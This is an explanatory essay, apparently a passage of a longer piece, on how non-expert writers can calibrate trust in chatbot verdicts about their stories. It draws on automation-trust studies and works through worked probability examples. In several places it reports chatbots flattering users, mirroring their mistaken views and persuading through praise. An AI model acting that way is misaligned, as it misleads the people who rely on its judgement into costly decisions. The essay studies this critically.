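Using a machine doesn't always correct misplaced trust or distrust in it. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller will run the pump by hand and never see the controller working well. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust fails to recover fully when a machine becomes more reliable. An operator who trusts the controller may check it less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with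 one leaving everything to the controller and the other doing everything by hand.

Trust also adjusts with a lag. A fault affects trust most at first, but smaller effects continue for some time, and trust recovers only gradually after a repair. Lee and See report that a time-series model of this process accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but operators can follow a regular pattern and still rely on the machine too much or too little.

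A simplified version shows why the lag matters. Suppose each result a person sees moves their trust (T) a fixed fraction (k) of the way towards the machine's actual reliability (R):

new T = T + k × (R − T)

If k is 0.2 and the machine's reliability drops from 90% to 60%, trust will be about 70% after five results and 63% after ten. A plant operator might see ten results in an hour. A writer who enters four contests a year would need two and a half years to see that many, even if every contest showed clearly whether the chatbot had been right. The company would probably have changed the model by then.

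### Where the loop breaks

A pilot whose aid reports a fault can check the gauges. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots used a partly unreliable aid that made predictions about aircraft. Knowing that the aid was imperfect helped them divide their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data. Each time pilots compare an aid's output with accurate data, they can learn something about how reliable it is. A writer who asks a chatbot to judge a story has no raw data on the story's quality to compare with the verdict.

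The contest may not teach the writer much about how good the chatbot's verdict was. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on real advice often arrives late, depends on many things besides the advice, or never arrives. A contest result may take months, and a story can lose because the judges dislike its genre or have just read three others like it. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own theory of consciousness may never get a result.

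A rejection is only weak evidence that a chatbot was wrong to call a story ready to submit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a contest shortlists 15% of the stories that are ready and 2% of those that aren't, and that the writer thinks the chatbot's verdict has a 50% chance of being right. If the story misses the shortlist, that chance falls only to 46%. Ten independent rejections would lower it to 19%. A place on the shortlist would raise it to 88%, but most ready stories don't get one. Even if the writer could find out for certain whether the story was ready, that would check only one verdict, and they would need to check many more to learn how often the chatbot is right.

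Acting on a verdict can also prevent the user from finding out whether it was right. If the chatbot gives a story a low score and the writer therefore never submits it, the writer won't learn whether an editor would have bought it.

Praise makes the problem worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreeable models reinforce what users already believe and discourage them from evaluating the output critically. In Jones and colleagues' conversations about reasoning questions, flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. Neither team measured whether praise stops people from seeking a second opinion, but it seems likely. A writer whose story gets an 8.5 has less reason to show it to someone else before submitting it than one whose story gets a 4. If so, writers will catch overly harsh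 verdicts more often than overly generous ones.

Experience with a system can change how much people trust it for reasons unrelated to its capability. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), people who corrected a system on a task with right answers came to trust it less, whether or not the corrections made it more accurate.

### The argument, premise by premise

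These problems suggest a general argument:

1. To calibrate their trust in a chatbot's verdicts, a person needs evidence of how good those verdicts are.
2. The evidence can come from the person's own judgement of the work, from outcomes or from other people's testing.
3. A non-expert can't judge the work reliably.
4. A non-expert rarely gets outcomes that show whether a verdict was right.
5. A non-expert's calibration therefore depends on other people's testing.

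Without evidence of how good a chatbot's verdicts are, someone could trust it the right amount by luck, but would have no reason to change that amount when the model changed. Lee and See allow for trust in people we have never seen at work, such as engineers, whom we trust because of the education and regulation behind their profession. But education and regulation partly work by testing people, and nobody seems to certify chatbots as judges of fiction.

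A non-expert can also borrow someone else's judgement. For example, a writer who gets a professional reader's opinion of a story the chatbot has also judged learns something about the chatbot as well as the story. A non-expert's calibration therefore depends on other people, who can either test the chatbot or judge the same work.

The premise about outcomes is true of the short-story writer but less true of a student. A student who asks a chatbot to mark each essay before handing it in gets the teacher's mark within weeks. After ten essays, the student might notice that the chatbot's marks are usually too high. They would still learn slowly, because even with 40 clear results, an observed success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The comparison also fails if the student revises the essay after seeing the chatbot's mark, because the teacher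 then marks a different essay.

### What partial expertise can do

The premise that non-experts can't judge the work is the most open to challenge, since few people know nothing about it. The short-story writer has probably read hundreds of stories. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) tested whether people can use limited ability to assess an adviser. They showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which box had more. Each volunteer answered, rated their confidence, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and then answered again. Half of them heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback.

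Even without feedback, people gave more weight to the more accurate advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people treat agreement with their own answer as a sign of accuracy, especially when they feel sure of that answer. This works if the person is right more often than chance and the adviser makes different mistakes. When there are two possible answers, a person who is right with probability a and an adviser who is right with probability b will agree with probability

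a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The table uses this formula to show how often people of different ability would agree with a good adviser and a poor one.

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| 55% | 54% | 51% | 3 points |
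| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The people in the experiment were right about 70% of the time, so their own judgment gave them some basis for assessing the chatbot. Someone who is right 55% of the time would need thousands of stories to detect a 3-point difference reliably. Partial expertise therefore makes it easier to assess a chatbot, which is hardest for the people who most need its help.

Non-experts can learn more from whether a chatbot agrees with them if they are more confident when they are more likely to be right. A writer may be only 55% accurate about whether stories are ready but nearly always right about spelling. However, agreement about spelling is evidence only of the chatbot's ability to check spelling.

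Pescetelli and Yeung also warn that agreement misleads people who share their adviser's mistakes. A sycophantic chatbot will tend to agree with the writer's overestimate of the story, and the writer will then take this agreement as evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

Jones and colleagues' experiments with chatbots were less encouraging than the one with dots. In one experiment without feedback, an assistant that had argued for four wrong answers in a row persuaded 89% of people on a fifth question, compared with 90% for an assistant that had been right four times. People did rate the consistently wrong assistant as more often incorrect, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale.

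In a later experiment, the assistant disagreed with some answers that people had felt confident about. Without feedback, people accepted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. They resisted some wrong claims, but this didn't make them warier of the assistant on the final question. But the researchers deliberately included questions that people had answered confidently and wrongly. In ordinary life, confidence is probably a better sign of being right, so the experiments may understate what people can learn.

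People don't always use the skills they have. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals with a machine's help. They followed the machine's wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right.

People's reliance on automation also depends on their self-confidence. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were more confident, than in an unfamiliar one. In another study they describe, students had more self-confidence than pilots and were less willing to hand tasks to automation. A first-time writer might reject a sound criticism out of confidence or accept a bad one out of hesitancy, and wouldn't discover either mistake through experience alone.

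### How people say they adjust their trust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey about ChatGPT that asked 192 people how they deal with hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. The survey ran in December 2024 and early January 2025. Almost all respondents lived in Germany or Switzerland, and 79% used language models at least weekly.

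Of the 187 who used these models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations. Their experiences and the survey's example had not changed how much 49% trusted the models, but 20% trusted them slightly less and 31% much less. Thirty-eight percent said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One respondent said they were more likely to check an answer if a mistake would matter more, if they knew less about the subject or if the answer seemed illogical. Others followed their intuition.

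Ryser and colleagues interpret these habits as calibrated trust that depends on the context, but some are better described as sensible changes in reliance. One person reported trusting answers completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes raise the threshold for acting on an answer but don't make the chatbot less accurate, so this person may have been adjusting the threshold without knowing how often the chatbot was right.

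The study surveyed people once and relied on what they said about themselves. Some respondents said they always verified answers but also admitted accepting the chatbot's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey in which only 27% of users in Germany checked AI-generated content, which suggests that the study's figure of 38% for "always" verifying answers may be too high. The study's own example of a hallucination also caused at least two respondents to lose trust. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so they seem too confident that the results represent people from similar cultures.

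The study was also about factual errors, which people can sometimes recognise or look up. Even so, 14% didn't know whether they had encountered any. One said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". A writer could say the same about inflated scores, which are much harder to check.

### Who should do the work of calibration

Ryser and colleagues leave most of the responsibility with users, because language models can't reliably indicate their own uncertainty. They recommend that users check important answers, learn how the models work and use their intuition, although they note that intuition can produce unwarranted confidence. When the answer is a verdict on quality, this advice leaves the person with the least evidence to judge whether it is right.

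Publishing track records would keep calibrated trust as the goal and give users the evidence they lack. Lee and See advise designers to show a machine's past performance and how it varies with the situation. Existing accuracy figures for language-model judges mostly come from other kinds of work, and Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that ordinary users can interpret benchmark scores. A more useful record might show that a chatbot called 300 unpublished stories ready to submit, and that at least three of five editors agreed with it on 130 of them. A writer whose story the chatbot called ready could then start from a 43% chance that the verdict was right, give or take about 6 points.

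At $60 a reading, 1,500 readings would cost $90,000. A large developer could easily afford that for short stories, but would have to repeat the test for business plans, essays and every new model. The record would also give only an average, so it couldn't show whether this writer's story was one of the 130. People might not use the record well, either. A poor track record ought to reduce trust, but Suresh and colleagues found that four kinds of information about a system all increased people's trust in its recommendations.

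Chiou and Lee (2023) argue in *Trusting Automation* that designers should support an ongoing process of trusting, rather than try to maximise trust or even calibrate it. They contend that as systems become more capable, responding to people and resolving conflicts between goals may matter more than reliability and reliance. This is a shift from the main emphasis of the 2004 review that Lee wrote with See.

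In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee define responsivity as the ability to anticipate what people need and respond usefully in varied situations. This includes telling people about a limitation when it matters, instead of leaving it to the terms of use. A responsive chatbot might ask whether the writer wants to win the contest or improve the story, and explain that it can't estimate the chance of winning without knowing about the other entries.

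Benk and Sokol also want AI to help with more than the final choice. They treat following an AI's recommendation as delegation, which is only one way to handle uncertainty. AI could instead help people clarify their goals or choose a strategy, such as starting with a small step. This would suit the writer, who has to decide what the fee is worth as well as whether the story is good.

The weakness of this approach is that a flattering chatbot can seem very responsive, because a writer who hopes for praise receives it and feels understood. Chiou and Jessica Lee's criteria partly address this by requiring a system to put shared goals ahead of an individual's when the two conflict. But the pair were writing about teams with a commander, a role nobody has in a private chat. They also acknowledge that no specific instrument yet measures responsivity. Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) were working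 on one in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*. Until such an instrument exists, the writer would have to judge whether the chatbot's response was useful or merely pleasant, which requires the same missing evidence.

If the duty fell on developers, they would have to make a chatbot express doubt or decline to give a score when its verdict was likely to be wrong. One reason to place the duty on them is that they control the cues that make a system seem trustworthy, and can design those cues badly even when they mean well (Liao and Sundar, 2022, *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*). Developers can also pay for large tests and see how a new model differs from the old one, which users can't do.

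But to know when a chatbot should express doubt, developers would need the same expert judgements that a track record requires. Adding "I may be wrong" to every score would not help the writer tell a good verdict from a bad one. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. And some users would ignore the warning. Participants in Suresh and colleagues' study followed wrong recommendations even when they could see that the system's confidence was low. Declining to give a score would be harder to ignore, though the writer could still paste the story into another company's chatbot.

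## What a non-expert can do with a raw verdict

Until developers publish track records for their chatbots' verdicts, the short-story writer has to use evidence that is easier to get. The writer can ask in ways that remove some known sources of error, and can test the chatbot on stories that other people have already judged.

Much of the research behind this advice comes from tasks other than judging quality. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that studies of over-reliance have mainly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. The table lists eight steps with the closest evidence for each. The procedure as a whole is an inference from these separate results.

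| Step | Closest evidence | Verdicts on quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your own judgement first | People diagnosing skin conditions from photographs | No |
| Replace "is it good?" with narrower questions | A model marking physics exams | Partly |
| Leave out who wrote it and what you hope to hear | A model's feedback on poems, arguments and maths | Yes |
| Start a new conversation | Messages designed to invite agreement | No |
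| Compare it with a work of known standing, in both orders | Models choosing between two chatbot answers | Yes, but without a known work |
| Ask again in new chats | Models marking student essays | Yes |
| Ask for specific defects and check them | People checking answers to problems | No |
| Give the total score the least weight | Models scoring essays and short stories | Yes |

### Judging the work first

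A writer can write down their own opinion before reading the chatbot's verdict, because after seeing a score of 8.5 they can't find out what they would have thought without it. A few sentences are enough, such as "the middle drags, and I can't tell whether the ending is clear".

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that make people think before they accept advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least for single decisions. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Some decided before seeing an AI's suggestion, and others saw it from the start. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestion first did worse. The same was true of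 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict can lower accuracy when the AI is the better judge, because a firm first opinion can stop someone from accepting good advice. When lay people judged photographs with the help of a language model's explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The AI was right about 10 of every 12 photographs, so they gained 7.7 points overall. If those two effects stayed the same, the advice would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. Across all the kinds of explanation, people with help were right 75.8% of the time and the AI alone was right 83.3%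 of the time, so they would have done better to follow it on every photograph.

Measures that force people to think do not always work either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. The most effective measures were often the ones people found most frustrating. The writer has no experimenter to enforce the step and will be tempted to skip it.

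The writer should also keep the note out of the chat, because a chatbot that is told the middle drags may repeat that opinion. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people completed survival ranking tasks alone and then with an AI assistant. Training people to prompt against sycophancy made the assistant less likely to mirror their wrong rankings, but it did not stop their errors from spreading into its advice.

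### Asking for the verdict

"Is it good?" invites a single answer about grammar, structure and market prospects, although the chatbot may judge them with very different accuracy. The writer could instead ask narrower questions, such as where a reader might lose track of who sent the letter, or which scene could be cut without changing the ending. When DeepSeek marked physics exams, it gave the same mark far more consistently on structured questions than on essays, though a consistent mark can still be wrong. Narrow questions also miss any fault that nobody asks about, so a story can be dull even if they turn up no problems. They can also lead the chatbot to report a fault that isn't there, so the writer should tell it that "nowhere" is an acceptable answer.

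The request should leave out who wrote the story, how long it took and whether the writer wants praise or severity, since claiming authorship makes feedback more positive. "Assess this short story for a contest with these rules" is enough. Starting a new conversation removes earlier praise and arguments from what the model receives. It doesn't remove notes supplied by a memory feature, so the writer should switch that feature off. A new conversation also doesn't correct for a chatbot that is generous to everyone.

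An 8.5 has no fixed scale, but comparing the story with others can give the writer reference points. The writer might paste in a story from last year's shortlist, ask which of the two is stronger, then repeat the question in another new chat with the order reversed. If the winner changes with the order, the result is a tie. Losing to a prizewinner tells the writer little, so it helps to include a story that an editor rejected. If the writer's story beats the rejected one and loses to the shortlisted one, it ranks roughly between them. It is also better to remove names, dates and prizes first and to choose recent or obscure stories, because the model may have learned a famous story's reputation in training.

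Asking for a verdict three times, each in a new chat, shows whether it is stable, although averaging the answers can't remove an error they all share. In a small study by Kim and colleagues, some people lost confidence in ChatGPT when they saw it change its answer. That reaction makes sense if the chatbot calls a story "ready" in one chat and "not ready" in the next, but not if its score only moves from 8.5 to 8.2.

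It is most useful to ask the chatbot for specific defects and to have it quote the passage where each occurs. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Quoted passages make the defects easier to check. A chatbot asked for five defects will probably list five even if the story has fewer, so the writer should act on the ones they can confirm and keep the rest as questions for a human reader.

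The total score deserves the least weight. It doesn't point to a passage the writer can check, and models' scores for stories and essays tend to bunch together. The writer can still learn something from it by comparing it with the scores the same chatbot gives other stories.

### The known-quality test

The simplest way to test a chatbot's verdicts is to give it one piece the writer knows to be poor and one they know to be good, and see whether the verdicts differ. This resembles a method of training control-room operators in which trainees see the machine fail before they rely on it.

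Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested that method on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, half of the students used an aid that handled all ten faults correctly. For the other half, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure the students knew.

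Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid did not report the tenth or the thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met silent failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

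The warning alone left most students unprepared. After the aid failed once in the main session, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. With about ten people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the initial difference is too large to be due to chance.

The lesson did not carry over to the aid's other function. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

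A single failure can have a lasting effect on how much people check. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who saw the aid fail at the start needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust. But they kept opening 97.4% of the readings needed to check its diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure.

All of this concerns instruments. Watching a chatbot praise a bad story may make a writer similarly careful, but that is an inference. If it does, the lesson will probably be just as narrow. A writer who sees the chatbot overlook faults in a bad story would learn to look for faults it hasn't mentioned, but might still accept every fault it invents in a good one. The test should therefore check whether the chatbot invents faults as well as whether it overlooks them.

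To test a chatbot's verdicts, a non-expert needs someone else's judgement of which story is good. A past prize winner can serve as the good story. Poor stories are harder to find because magazines don't publish what they reject, but the writer may have an old one that a workshop agreed had failed. A non-expert can also damage a good story by cutting the scene that explains the ending or putting two scenes in the wrong order, and can tell that the damaged copy is worse without being an editor. The tester then submits each story in its own new chat, using the same wording each time.

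If the winner gets 8.8 and the poor story gets 8.4, an 8.5 for the writer's own story is little evidence that it is good. If the scores are 8.8 and 5, the chatbot can at least tell those two apart, though it may still misjudge borderline stories.

Testing a chatbot on one good and one poor story gives little evidence either way. The judge in the earlier example passes 90% of ready work and 50% of unready work. It would separate the two stories correctly 45% of the time and pass both 45% of the time, so one pair is often not enough to distinguish it from a judge that passes everything. The writer's effort is best spent on adding poor stories. If its errors on different stories are independent, this judge would pass five unready stories in a row only about 3% of the time, whereas a judge that passes 80% of unready work would do so 33% of the time. The poor stories also need to have the kinds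 of flaws the writer's own story might have, since almost any chatbot will notice a page of broken sentences.

### Warnings and lessons

Reading a warning is much easier than running such a test, but it seems to help less. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each designed to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. 15.9% changed their diagnosis with a prominent warning, compared with 15.3% without one. The estimate is imprecise, and the students relied on the advice so little that a warning could hardly have reduced their reliance further. Still, diagnosing an ambiguous case is more like judging a story than most tasks in this research are.

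A warning that reduces reliance on bad advice can also reduce reliance on good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from a law-school admission test and guess how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Everyone answered alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately bad. The researchers tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and hints in place of a direct answer. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally made people reject good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. People's confidence also rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly.

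General suspicion has a similar drawback. TRR 318, a German research group, reports in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* that urging people to be sceptical of AI advice on classifying images did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Teaching people about AI has produced mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half of the time, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. Reading the text did not reduce how often students adopted wrong recommendations. According to a University of Warwick summary under the same title, it also made them reject more of the correct ones.

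Longer training doesn't guarantee that people will catch a chatbot's errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

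In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a brief workshop made middle-school students less willing to accept vague prompts in a science task and more likely to ask follow-up questions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people were right more often if they knew more about chatbots and less often if they trusted it more. This is a correlation, so knowing more about chatbots may not have caused the better answers.

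An experiment by Manzey suggests that training can help prevent automation bias if people see the machine fail. Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), had said that the bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The writer would probably gain more from spending half an hour testing the chatbot on a few stories they already know than from reading about how language models work.

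### What a pass or a fail is worth

Suppose the writer somehow knew that the chatbot passes 90% of ready stories and 50% of unready ones, and that 30% of stories like theirs are ready. A pass would then raise the chance that the story is ready from 30% to 44%, and a fail would lower it to 8%.

Whether to enter depends on how much the writer stands to gain or lose. Suppose that, after a $25 fee, entering a ready story gains $50 on average and entering an unready one loses $15. The average loss is smaller than the fee because even weak stories occasionally do well. By the earlier formula, entering pays when the chance of being ready is above 15/(15 + 50), or 23%. After a pass, the writer should enter, for an average gain of about $13. After a fail, the writer should keep the fee, because entering would lose about $10 on average. Without a verdict, entering would still gain $4.50 on average,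 so the chatbot is useful here only because a fail would change the writer's decision.

Suppose a novelist would gain $20,000 by giving up a salary if the book is ready, and lose $40,000 if it isn't. Quitting makes financial sense only if the book has at least a 67% chance of being ready. If the same rates apply, a book that the chatbot passes has a 44% chance, so quitting on the basis of a pass would lose the novelist almost $14,000 on average.

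The rates are invented, and a real writer would be guessing at them. The table shows what happens when one of them is wrong.

| What is actually true | Ready after a pass | Ready after a fail | Enter the contest? | Give up the salary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed rates | 44% | 8% | Only after a pass | No |
| Only 10% of such work is ready | 17% | 2% | No | No |
| 70% of such work is ready | 81% | 32% | Yes, even after a fail | Only after a pass |
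| The chatbot passes 80% of unready work | 33% | 18% | Only after a pass | No |
| The chatbot passes 90% of unready work | 30% | 30% | Yes, even after a fail | No |

In the last row, the chatbot passes ready and unready work equally often, so its verdict carries no information. The writer enters only because the odds already favoured entering before the verdict.

A wrong guess costs the novelist far more than the story writer. If the writer assumes that 30% of such stories are ready when the truth is 10%, entering after a pass loses about $4 on average. A novelist who assumes 70% when the truth is 30% expects to gain about $8,500 after a pass but loses almost $14,000 on average. People tend to be optimistic about their own work, so the novelist risks making this expensive mistake.

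### When to ask a person

The same arithmetic shows when a human reader is worth paying for. Suppose a reader correctly classifies 80% of ready work and 80% of unready work, and makes mistakes unrelated to the chatbot's. If work that passed the chatbot also passes the reader, the chance that it is ready rises from 44% to 76%, above the novelist's threshold. Getting the reader's opinion before deciding is worth about $2,450 on average to the novelist but only about $2.40 to the short-story writer, who should enter without paying $60 for a reading.

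The stakes are higher when a decision can't be undone, even if little money is involved. A literary agent who turns down a novel may not read it again, so a writer who sends it out too early can lose the chance to have a better draft considered. A student can usually revise an essay after a practice mark, but not after the final submission.

The writer also needs a human reader when the chatbot's reasons offer nothing to check. If it justifies the 8.5 by citing an assured voice and well-judged pacing, further questions will mostly produce similar statements. The same applies when the verdict depends on how the request is framed. If the story passes only when the writer mentions two years of work, or wins a comparison only when it comes first, the writer has learned how the request affects the verdict but very little about the story. A change in the verdict is evidence of this only if it is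 larger than the usual difference between repeated runs.

Complexity may be another reason, though the evidence comes from medicine. *ChatGPT versus expert feedback on clinical reasoning questions* compared medical students who received feedback from ChatGPT with others who received it from experts. The ChatGPT group averaged 74.7 out of 120 on a test, and the expert group averaged 78.5. The difference was not significant, and it was smaller ten days later. But the students with expert feedback did clearly better on cases of complicated urinary tract infection.

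A reader who hears about the 8.5 first may shift their opinion towards it, as the physicians in Xu's study did with the AI's diagnoses. The writer should hand over the story alone and share their own notes and the chatbot's unconfirmed complaints only after the reader has formed an opinion. Columbia DBMI reports that Xu similarly advises patients to arrive with observations and questions rather than a chatbot's diagnosis. Experts disagree about fiction, so one reader's opinion isn't final either, but the chatbot's score won't have influenced it.

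### Criticism from a machine

All this caution can lead to disuse. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT on quiz problems, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts. They followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only about 4%. Part of that difference may reflect how often ChatGPT was right, since students could ignore a correct suggestion only when they received one.

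Dismissing a chatbot may hurt the least knowledgeable people most. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26, and the weakest students gained the most. The students did not appear to know whether the AI had helped or hurt them, since both groups rated it as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed.

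In the comparison of ChatGPT's feedback with experts', students also became more critical of AI once the researchers told them it had helped write the feedback. Some of that criticism may be healthy, but a comment's source matters much less when writers can check the comment against their own text.

The writer can try out even a criticism that they can't check in this way. If the chatbot says the ending is rushed, the writer can draft a longer one, leave both versions for a week and then show them to a friend without saying which is new. If the advice was bad, the writer can go back to the old draft. A low verdict also deserves attention, unless the writer asked the chatbot to be harsh, because the judge in the example fails only 10% of ready work.
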